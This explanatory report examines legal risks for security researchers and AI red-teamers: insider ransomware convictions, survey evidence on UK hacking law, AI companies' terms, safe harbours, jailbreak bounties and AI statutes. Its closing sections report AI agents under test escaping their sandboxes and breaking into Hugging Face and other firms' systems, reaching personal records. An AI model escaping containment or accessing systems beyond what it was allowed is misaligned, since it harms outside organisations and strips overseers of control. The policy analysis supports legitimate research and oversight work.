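In 2023 two Americans whose job was to help companies recover from cyberattacks began attacking companies themselves. According to The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences*, Ryan Goldberg worked for the security firm Sygnia, and Kevin Martin negotiated with attackers for DigitalMint. With Angelo Martino, another negotiator, they used ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. One victim paid about $1.2 million in bitcoin. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 to conspiring to obstruct commerce by extortion, and each received a four-year sentence, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*.

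While negotiating for five other ransomware victims, Martino also told the attackers how much insurance each victim had and what its negotiating position was, according to the US Department of Justice. The attackers paid him for this information, which helped them extract the largest possible ransoms.

A Dutch case is closer to vulnerability research. Privacy-Web describes a 21-year-old who worked for the security company Hadrian and volunteered for the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, which searches the internet for flaws and warns the companies affected. He also broke into companies' systems, stole confidential data and demanded ransoms, and one victim paid nearly €750,000. The prosecutor called him "white hat by day, black hat by night". He received four years in prison. *Dutch Hacker Goes to Jail for Stealing Data, Deploying Ransomware* (Stahie, 2023) lists convictions for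 extortion, hacking, theft and money laundering.

None of these men is known to have relied on an exemption, and none of the exemptions would have covered a ransom demand. Martino was able to harm his clients because they trusted him, and hacking law can do little about that. The Dutch volunteer could perhaps have used his research to explain scanning a company's systems, but not asking for money.

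The cases are more of a problem for the planned British defence, which would depend partly on professional accreditation. All four men had jobs that would probably count as evidence of good character under such a scheme. Accreditation can exclude people who are incompetent or have a criminal record, but it can't detect a professional who commits crimes in secret. Any exemption based on accreditation would still need conditions about what the person did.

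### Do broader exemptions make hackers harder to prosecute?

Supporters of reform often argue that other countries have protected researchers without trouble. The Record reported in May 2026 that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws than Britain, and that none of them had reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. It gave no official source for this. CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp Launches Report Showing UK Lagging Behind Peer Nations*, which announced a comparison of several countries, offers no prosecution figures either. No government is known to have evaluated how its exemption affects prosecutions, so the only evidence for the claim is what advocates say and the absence of complaints.

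That absence means little, because in most of the five countries an accused hacker has no special exemption to plead:

- **Germany** has not enacted its draft exemption.
- **The United States** has a federal charging policy that creates no enforceable rights.
- **France**, by Child's account, has relaxed prosecutors' usual duty to bring a case when the person was doing legitimate security work.
- **The Netherlands** relies mainly on prosecutors' policy, although its courts apply a similar test. NCSC-NL's *Finding vulnerabilities in IT systems*, guidance from the national cybersecurity centre, tells readers that they may not look for flaws in other people's systems without permission.
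- **Belgium** alone has a research exemption in statute, and only since 2023.

Prosecutors are unlikely to complain about a policy they control. Statutory exemptions are a harder test of whether exemptions are abused, but Belgium's is recent and Portugal's, which is not on The Record's list, dates only from 2025. The Dutch convictions show that a country can protect researchers and still punish both a serious criminal and a well-meaning intruder who went too far, but they are only individual cases.

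The opposite claim, that criminals would abuse a legal defence for security research, has no better support. Lord Vallance warned of loopholes in January 2025, citing "considerable concerns" among the police about criminals breaking into systems under the pretext of looking for flaws, according to Computer Weekly's *Vallance rejects latest charge to reform UK hacking laws* (2025). TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 52* records that Chris Philp, a minister in the previous government, made much the same argument a year earlier. Neither minister is reported to have cited a case from a country that has such a defence.

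Vallance also raised the more practical problem that investigators would have to establish whether an intruder had acted in the public interest. Conviction figures would not show this extra work. A police force might spend weeks checking a false claim and still win the case, or drop a weak case because checking the claim was too expensive. Belgian investigators could say how often this happens, but no published figures are known.

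Some people who want a defence share the government's concerns. The Home Office's *Analysis of responses* (2023), which covers 43 replies to a consultation on the Computer Misuse Act, reports that several respondents wanted any defence to still allow effective prosecutions and respect system owners' rights. They also did not want it to protect "hack back", in which the victim of an attack breaks into the attacker's systems. A defence for people who find and report flaws could meet these conditions.

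The best official evidence on abuse is indirect and comes from American copyright law. Nobody objected to renewing the exemption for security research in 2024, although the process was open to public comment and the companies that first opposed the exemption would have had good reason to report any abuse. This does not prove that nobody has misused the exemption, since a criminal who breaks an access control may face other charges instead.

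### What the surveys measured

The most widely quoted figure on deterrence in Britain is that 71% of threat intelligence researchers worry about breaking the Computer Misuse Act by accident. It comes from CyberUp Campaign's *Bringing the UK’s cyber laws into the 21st century* (2023), a survey of 79 security professionals over three weeks that autumn. Far fewer of them answered the questions behind the main findings:

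| Finding | Answers behind it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 71% of threat intelligence researchers worried about breaking the law by accident | 10 of 14 | Includes people who worried only occasionally |
| Lost business put up to £3 billion of the industry's revenue at risk | 6 of 20 said they had lost contracts or customers | Counts all the revenue of the affected firms, not just the lost business |
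| Firms may have lost about 16,850 staff to competitors in more permissive countries | 3 of 17 said they had lost at least 50 | Projects three answers onto the whole industry, which implies a loss of more than a quarter of its workforce |

The 14 researchers were not a random sample. People who have had trouble with a law are more likely to answer a campaign's questions about it, and every respondent who gave a view supported a new defence. Even if the sample had been random, the true share who worried could plausibly lie anywhere between about 45% and 88%.

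The campaign's members also stand to gain from a change in the law. NCC Group's *Now is the Time to CyberUp* describes the firm as a founding member and says the law creates risks for its own research teams. The answers may still be accurate, since firms that sell security research are well placed to know what the law prevents, but these firms also have a commercial reason to emphasise it.

The survey's most useful question was about behaviour. Respondents said that fear of breaking the Act had led them to drop, or never start, about a third of their threat intelligence investigations. They also reported halting more than a third of their vulnerability research. If these figures are roughly right, the losses are large. But CyberUp's conclusion that a better law would have at least tripled the benefits of British vulnerability research does not follow from them. People who finish about two-thirds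 of their projects would increase their output by about half if they finished them all.

An earlier survey has similar limits. CyberUp Campaign's *4 out of 5 cyber security professionals worry about breaking the law* reports that 80% of respondents had this worry in 2020. The campaign ran the survey with techUK, a trade association for technology companies. Both surveys found the concern to be common among their respondents, but neither can show how common it is in the profession.

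### How two-thirds became a stronger claim

CyberUp also cites a Home Office call for evidence, telling Parliament in January 2026 that two-thirds of respondents believed the Act gave legitimate security work too little protection. According to Computer Weekly, the figure came from a freedom-of-information request that the campaign made in 2021. In its 2023 survey report, CyberUp had described the result more cautiously, saying that two-thirds had raised concerns about the current protections or sought clarification of them. The two-thirds may therefore include respondents who asked what the law covers but did not say that it protects too little.

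The Home Office's *Review of the Computer Misuse Act 1990* (2023) says 51 stakeholders responded to its call for evidence, so two-thirds would be about 34. It confirms that defences were one of the main issues they raised, but does not give the two-thirds figure. The call was open to anyone and also covered police powers, sentencing and other subjects. The responses are good evidence that many interested organisations had noticed a problem, but they don't reliably show how many researchers had changed their work.

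Child's evidence to MPs shows how such figures can gain authority as people repeat them. One MP asked whether countries with more permissive laws had more security workers and better protection. Child said that, as he understood it, they did, but he referred to the CyberUp campaign's business modelling and surveys because his specialism was criminal law. Three weeks later, according to TheyWorkForYou, the opposition spokesman, Ben Spencer, told the same committee that Child had "made clear" that the United States and Israel were benefiting. Spencer was treating a claim that came largely from the campaign as independent expert evidence.

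Child's argument about how the law deters people is stronger, because it does not depend on the surveys. When another MP suggested that no prosecutor would charge a helpful researcher, Child agreed that prosecutions were not the main problem. But he said a company still has to insure and train its staff and keep records, and it can hardly give the authorities a detailed list of its own crimes. Prosecutors' restraint does not solve that problem, because the work is still illegal.

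In the United States, NTIA, a less partisan sponsor, convened a group of companies and researchers that surveyed security researchers for a 2016 report. About 60% of respondents gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. That figure still measures what people say they might do. It also concerns reporting rather than research, so some respondents may have done the research and then kept quiet or published it without telling the company.

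### Threats that stopped or delayed research

Individual disputes are firmer evidence, although they cannot show how much research is lost overall. The recording industry's letter to Edward Felten delayed his team's paper on digital watermarks by about four months. In Boston, a temporary court order stopped the students' 2008 talk on subway tickets, and a judge lifted the order only after the conference had ended.

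A longer delay began in 2013, when Volkswagen persuaded the High Court in London to block a paper on a flaw in car immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without its key. The researchers, from the University of Birmingham and Radboud University in the Netherlands, published it in 2015 after agreeing to leave out one sentence. An exemption from hacking law would not have helped them, because Volkswagen's claim concerned confidential information.

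Before Belgium adopted its exemption, Inti De Ceukelaire of the bug bounty company Intigriti faced legal action for disclosing a flaw, according to teiss' *Belgium leads the way with new legal framework protecting ethical hackers*. Criminal convictions of well-meaning researchers seem rare. Ed Parsons, another Intigriti executive, acknowledges in Computer Weekly's *Ethical hackers can be heroes* that prosecutions under Britain's Act and similar laws have been fairly few. He thinks this is mainly because most attackers are abroad, beyond police reach.

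The volunteer project disclose.io keeps a public list of legal threats against security researchers. The list shows that threats happen, but not what share of researchers receive them, and it misses researchers who quietly gave in. It also misses work that was dropped before anyone objected, such as when a researcher chose a safer subject on a lawyer's advice.

The disputes are strong evidence that legal risk has delayed or suppressed some useful work. Estimates of how much, such as CyberUp's one-third, are guesses. An exemption would recover only part of the loss, because some of the legal threats relied on contracts, trade secrets or confidentiality.

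### Evidence about AI testers

No known published survey has counted the AI tests that researchers abandoned for legal reasons. The AI researchers' open letter is evidence that they worry about legal risk, but not that they cancelled experiments. The Register of Copyrights found no concrete example of research that section 1201 had deterred.

Some testers change what they study, as their preference for Meta's open models suggests. They still do research, but not on the hosted systems that many people use. An exemption from criminal law would not reverse this shift if companies could still block testers' access.

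The clearest evidence of lost AI testing concerns child sexual abuse images. Developers can name the test they do not run and the law that stops them. Their account is credible, even without a count of the tests not run, because the criminal ban plainly covers the test.

There is even less evidence about abuse by people claiming to test AI. The people Microsoft accused of using stolen keys to make harmful images are not known to have claimed to be doing research. Few exemptions clearly cover AI testing, so impostors have had little to exploit. The record so far is therefore almost no guide to what would happen under a broader rule.

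Universities could provide better evidence without much extra work. Their lawyers and ethics committees see proposals before the work begins and could record which AI tests they refused or altered and which law worried them.

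## What do AI companies promise outside testers?

AI companies promise outside testers very little protection against losing their accounts. Some promise not to sue people who test in good faith. Some also pay for particular kinds of jailbreak, or relax a model's safeguards for people they have vetted.

Contracts matter less to researchers who own what they are testing. A thermostat maker would need a court order to stop the research, but a company that hosts a model can close the researcher's account. Downloaded models fall in between. Under the Llama 2 licence, people lost the right to use the model if they used its outputs in intellectual property litigation, but Meta could not switch off a copy on someone's own computer.

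### How a company can end a project

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company limit, suspend or terminate a user's access if it suspects a violation. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside Europe, let the company close an account if it determines that the user broke the rules or that the use "could cause risk or harm" to OpenAI or anyone else. Read literally, the second ground could cover a test that embarrasses OpenAI.

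A user who thinks OpenAI made a mistake can appeal to its support team. After that, the user must normally go to arbitration, unless they opted out within 30 days of opening the account. OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous year, whichever is more. A researcher who loses months of work therefore has little to gain from a claim.

According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research by early 2024. The paper leaves out most details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot judge whether the suspensions were fair. Midjourney did not refund suspended users, and it blocked their credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder for them to open new accounts.

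The paper also describes how some researchers adapt by choosing milder attacks or testing text instead of images, while others share their findings only with close contacts. These accounts come from informal conversations among people who were already doing such research, and the paper acknowledges that they leave out those who were deterred altogether.

### What the terms forbid

Anthropic bans jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization". It also forbids using a new or borrowed account to get around a ban. OpenAI forbids users to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations", and its contract for businesses and developers has the same rule.

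On Anthropic's models, the jailbreak and the second account in act (a) of the opening example therefore both breach the contract, even if neither breaks hacking or copyright law. A colleague who lends the researcher an account also breaches the contract.

Anthropic's policy allows security research on systems the user owns or has permission to test, so act (b), having the model write an exploit and running it, can comply. The model's safeguards may still block the request, but Anthropic says a block does not by itself indicate a violation. The policy's ban on weapons work has no similar exception, so a researcher could lose their account for act (d), asking for help with a pathogen, even though it is probably lawful. The policy also bans act (c), the test for illegal sexual images.

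A company can ban misuse without banning adversarial testing. In 2024 Cohere, a smaller developer, allowed deliberate attacks on its models if testers reported any harmful output immediately and used that output only to document the attack.

### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors, proposes two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which the company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim for circumvention, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. The promise would cover research on any behaviour the usage policy prohibits, including bias and dangerous advice as well as security.

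In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

The second commitment is a technical safe harbour, under which the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. This is harder to run, because at first a researcher's prompts may look just like an attacker's. The paper suggests two ways to tell them apart:

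- **Review before the research.** Universities or other trusted bodies would decide who gets access, and would be responsible for any misuse through their API keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social-media data. The weakness is that companies could choose only friendly partners.
- **Review after a suspension.** Researchers would register their topic, timetable and API key in advance. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff would check whether the prompts matched the registered project. A researcher who was still suspended could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within a fixed time such as 30 days.

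The second method is more practical because companies could start it without giving up control of access. But one suggested check is whether the account belongs to a recognised research institution. Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney repeatedly banned, co-wrote the paper and might have failed that check.

The paper argues that a safe harbour would not encourage misuse, because people would have to justify their conduct afterwards. This is convincing for lawsuits, since a company could still sue an impostor, but less convincing for accounts, because an attacker whose account stays open during a review can keep using the model. That is a good reason to require testers to register first.

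### What companies offered in 2024

The paper compared seven companies' policies as of early 2024. None offered a full legal safe harbour for research beyond security. OpenAI came closest, after adding "academic model safety research" to its existing promise in response to an early draft of the paper. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research, and each reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The paper calls this sole discretion the most important thing to change, because it leaves little protection for a researcher whose findings the company dislikes.

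Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a visible way to appeal against enforcement. Some companies also ran access programmes for selected researchers, sometimes with free credits. Applicants might never hear back, and many believed that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies were implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed safety flaws. Longpre and others followed in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper on how outsiders should disclose flaws. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* cites that paper among the recommendations behind a standard promise that companies can now adopt.

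### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the safe harbor builds on earlier protections such as the Justice Department's charging policy. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to take no legal action, and to make limited exceptions to its terms of service. It also agrees to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over the authorised work.

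The standard fixes the main weakness of the 2024 promises. HackerOne says a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and cannot withdraw the protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice in security research. But HackerOne does not name anyone to settle the dispute, and common practice is a poor guide to questions such as how many harmful answers a tester needs to collect.

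HackerOne's description of the standard does not mention account bans. This is a serious gap, because a company could keep its promise not to sue and still end the research by banning the researcher's account. In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Cohen welcomed the Copyright Office's view on new accounts, but that view does not require a company to let banned researchers back in.

Companies also have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older one, for ordinary security research, is on by default for new programmes. It is unclear whether any leading AI developer has opted in. Anthropic's disclosure programme, which it had closed by May, had the older protection but no entry for the AI version (Anthropic, 2026). Its current bug bounty may differ.

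The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a bank builds a chatbot on another company's model, the bank can permit tests of its own software but cannot stop the model's developer from closing an account or suing.

### Bounties for some jailbreaks

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that do not count as ordinary security flaws. It covers hidden instructions that hijack someone's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also covers ways to evade account suspensions, so OpenAI may pay researchers for reporting a technique that its terms forbid them to use.

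OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks. The company may reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a clear fix, but it decides case by case. Excluding jailbreaks makes sense for a scheme meant to get flaws fixed, since developers rarely have one fix for a jailbreak. But the programme's rules also leave out much of the work that independent testers do. For example, a researcher who measures how often a model gives racist answers may find a real problem that isn't a discrete flaw.

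Companies pay for some jailbreaks through private programmes. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology, one that gets the model to answer a set of biosafety questions. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. An academic would need to check whether that agreement allows publication. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a system it had not yet released (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

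These programmes let testers do something the ordinary terms prohibit and give them a financial reason to report what they find. But the company chooses the subject and the testers, so the programmes are a poor substitute for independent research on questions the company would rather avoid.

### Fewer restrictions for vetted defenders

Developers also run private licensing schemes for named people. They check each person's identity and work, then let the model answer requests from that person that it would normally refuse. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) calls for broad access for defenders that "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

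OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Red is for advanced work such as developing exploits. Individuals can apply only for Blue and must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key. A company applying for either tier goes through a business identity check and a suitability review, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, and must enforce single sign-on to use Red.

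On its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI reduces refusals only for Red. Independent researchers without an approved organisation can therefore get relaxed safeguards on older models but not on the newest ones, whose abilities are least understood.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants describe their security work, verify their identity and confirm that they have the required security controls. Individuals can get only Defense Access. Anthropic reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access in depth with the US government, so its permission at that tier depends partly on the government.

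Anthropic may turn away organisations it cannot identify, those whose main business is not defence against cyberattacks, and those in countries where they might be forced to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. It can narrow or withdraw access later. For biology, Anthropic mentions a Life Sciences Verification Program, which can also adjust the safeguards for approved users.

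Vetting cannot exclude everyone who might misuse a model. According to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the company's checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The incident responders who turned to ransomware might well have passed such checks. Monitoring is a useful second check, and Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data for monitoring. Some testers will object because this lets the company see their unpublished methods.

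The schemes mainly help people use a model to test something else. Reduced refusals could also help a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the tester could see what the model can do without first jailbreaking it. But testing a model with reduced refusals does not show whether an ordinary user could get past the normal safeguards. A researcher studying this still needs permission to jailbreak the standard version, which neither scheme gives, since both companies' usual policies continue to apply.

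| Promise or scheme | Who is covered | For which acts | Are account bans addressed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal of 2024 | Good-faith researchers who follow the disclosure rules | Testing any behaviour the usage policy forbids | Yes, through review, appeals and reinstatement |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Good-faith researchers, if the company has adopted it | Testing AI systems the company owns or controls | Not in HackerOne's description |
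| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | People who take part in the programme | Finding listed safety flaws, but not jailbreaks | Not in the announcement |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Universal jailbreaks of a set challenge | Not in the announcement |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Approved individuals and organisations | Security work on systems they own or may test | No |
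| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Approved individuals and organisations | Security work within the approved tier | No, and Anthropic can withdraw access |

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also accept terms on outside evaluators.

### What a company cannot waive

A company's permission helps a tester against a charge of unauthorised access, but not against laws that ban the content a model might produce. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* therefore recommends that governments create their own safe harbours, where appropriate, for testing whether models produce illegal content.

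A company also cannot waive other people's rights. A tester who hijacks an AI agent may reach a shop's website, a stranger's email or software run by another firm. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires people testing the connections between models and outside tools to obey third parties' terms of service. OpenAI also warns Daybreak members that approval does not authorise them to test anyone else's systems.

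If a third party sues, the 2024 proposal would only require the company to state that the research was done in good faith. That could help in court, but the company would not have to pay for the researcher's lawyer. A company also cannot guarantee access that a government forbids. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models when an export order led the company to switch them off.

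The university researcher should get permission before starting, because Uber's agreements with its intruders did not make their earlier access lawful. A useful permission letter would list the accounts, kinds of prompts and dates it covers, and include the company's promise not to close the accounts for that work. The company may not answer. While preparing the 2024 proposal, Longpre's team emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy treated research and received no reply.

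## What do AI statutes say about testing, and who answers when a test harms outsiders?

AI statutes mostly require large developers to assess their own models, and don't protect outsiders who test those models from liability under hacking, copyright and contract law. The main exception is a voluntary European code, whose signatories promise not to retaliate against certain outside evaluators. The law is also unsettled on who is liable when a developer's own test harms someone else, which happened repeatedly in 2026.

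### State laws for developers

State and foreign laws on advanced AI have converged on a few duties for developers, starting with a written safety framework, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In August 2026, the disclose.io project examined what ten bills in seven states would mean for researchers, in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. The bills cover frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, and four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten creates an offence for researchers, but they also lack a safe harbour for authorised, good-faith security research that uses a frontier model.

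That finding concerns people who use a model to test other systems. California's SB 53 does no more for people who test the model itself. It requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far outside evaluators took part. It does not require them to give access to everyone who asks, or stop them from suing people who test without asking. Its whistleblower protections cover only employees, so they would not protect a university researcher who found the same danger from outside the company.

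The wording of some bills could make models less useful to security testers. Michigan's bill requires developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" (a large general-purpose model). The bill does not distinguish an attacker from a tester whose client has agreed to the work. Disclose.io argues that this duty gives developers another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking.

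The bills' thresholds are more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than any ordinary security test causes. But developers have to act on what a model could do, before any harm occurs, so their filters may also block requests for help with ordinary tests. Disclose.io calls this an inference and acknowledges that companies refused such requests before anyone drafted the bills. The inference is plausible, but nobody is known to have measured how many refusals the laws have added.

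Connecticut's law handles the problem best. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised, or that exceeds authorisation, and that impairs data or a system. Developers therefore don't have to plan for tests done with the owner's consent as a risk, though they may still refuse to help with them. Like many exemptions in hacking law, the definition does not help independent testers who lack consent.

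New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors work with the company's permission, so they have little to fear from hacking law. Their audits should give the public better evidence about models, but they do not protect a researcher who wants to investigate a question the audit didn't cover.

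### Federal proposals

Congress had three serious proposals before it in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how the government would use the results:

- The **FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
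- The **MONITOR Act** would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

None of the three is known to include a safe harbour for outside researchers. They would instead increase the number of people appointed to test. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have required independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That version would also have overridden new state laws on audits, as the Foundation for American Innovation noted, but the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in force. The White House has moved faster than Congress. Its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to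 hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

A duty to test does not make every test legal. A bill that required testing AI models for child sexual abuse images would need to exempt the testers from the criminal ban on such images.

### The European exemptions and the code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. Under Article 92, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access for them. A company that refuses risks a fine, so these experts have legally enforceable access that other outside testers lack, but only the Commission can appoint them.

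Two provisions exempt research from the EU AI Act. Article 2(6) covers AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Work exempt under Article 2(8) must still comply with other EU law.

Both exemptions free people only from duties under the AI Act. Those duties fall mainly on people who supply AI or use it professionally, so a researcher who only jailbreaks a released model has little need for either exemption. Neither exemption is a defence to a hacking charge or a breach-of-contract claim.

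The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers outsiders more. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The Code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to having independent evaluators test a model, with some exceptions, such as when a company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, signatories must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

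Signatories also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. "Technical" retaliation presumably includes closing an account, which HackerOne's description of its standard promise does not mention. To keep the protection, evaluators must:

- not deliberately disrupt the model's availability, unless the company allows it;
- not deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and keep no more than necessary if they come across it;
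- not deliberately use their access for anything that seriously endangers public safety;
- not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

These are good terms. The limit on delay is much shorter than the 90 days in the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, and the conditions about disruption and data depend on what the evaluator meant to do. But the promise does not clearly cover someone who opens an ordinary account and starts testing, because companies publish criteria and choose among applicants. The access is also limited to studying systemic risks, which excludes much research on bias. And because signatories make the commitment to the Commission, an evaluator who suffers retaliation may be able to do little except complain to it.

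### The tests that reached other organisations

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, note that Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records in response to OpenAI's announcement. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions.

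OpenAI has since told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the company has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state says some agents reached records containing employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

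SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally define a critical safety incident by actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. They also count some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. In California, the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A serious break-in at another company can therefore fall outside the reporting rule.

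### Does the European exemption cover an escape?

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models, asked both companies for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the inquiry on 14 October. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the requests cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. They also cover external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

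Some lawyers think the EU AI Act does not apply when an agent escapes during development. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and he thought it a stretch to say that a company has put such an agent into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

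The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but the Act's wording favours Scannell. Placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially, and OpenAI was not supplying anything to Hugging Face. The exception for testing in real-world conditions also fits poorly, because the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before release.

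The Commission may have a better argument about models that were already public. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model among the models involved. If Sol was on the EU market by then, OpenAI already had a duty to assess and reduce its risks, and an exemption for work before release would not obviously remove that duty. Bloomberg's sources suggested another theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

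The Commission has not reached a conclusion. Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

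### Who meant to break in?

American hacking law poses a different difficulty, because even the offence of reckless damage requires intentional access without permission. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that OpenAI never assigned its models to breach a real company. OpenAI's staff meant them to attack targets inside the test.

According to a complaint that draws on a report by the evaluation group METR, some agents wrote in their reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". But prosecutors cannot charge a model. A company can be guilty because of what its employees intended, but no court is known to have treated a model's reasoning as its developer's intent. Doing so would be odd if no employee had read that reasoning at the time.

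Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could still build a case, and cite two precedents. In United States v. Morris (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through a computer network and caused damage without further direction from him. In Bowen v. Porsche (2021), a judge allowed a claim that a remote software update had damaged customers' cars. But in both cases the defendant meant to access the machines and misjudged the effect. The precedents help show that a developer can be liable for damage it did not want, but they do not help show that a developer intended access it was trying to prevent.

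Warnings before the attack might strengthen the case. California alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. Staff who saw such signs and carried on may have been reckless, but that would not prove that another escape was their objective. Prosecutors still have a reason to try the argument, because in June 2026 the president ordered the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases involving AI.

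California's hacking law is broader, since it covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, relied on it when it sued OpenAI in September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the suit, which seeks court orders, not damages. LASST argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," as quoted in Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

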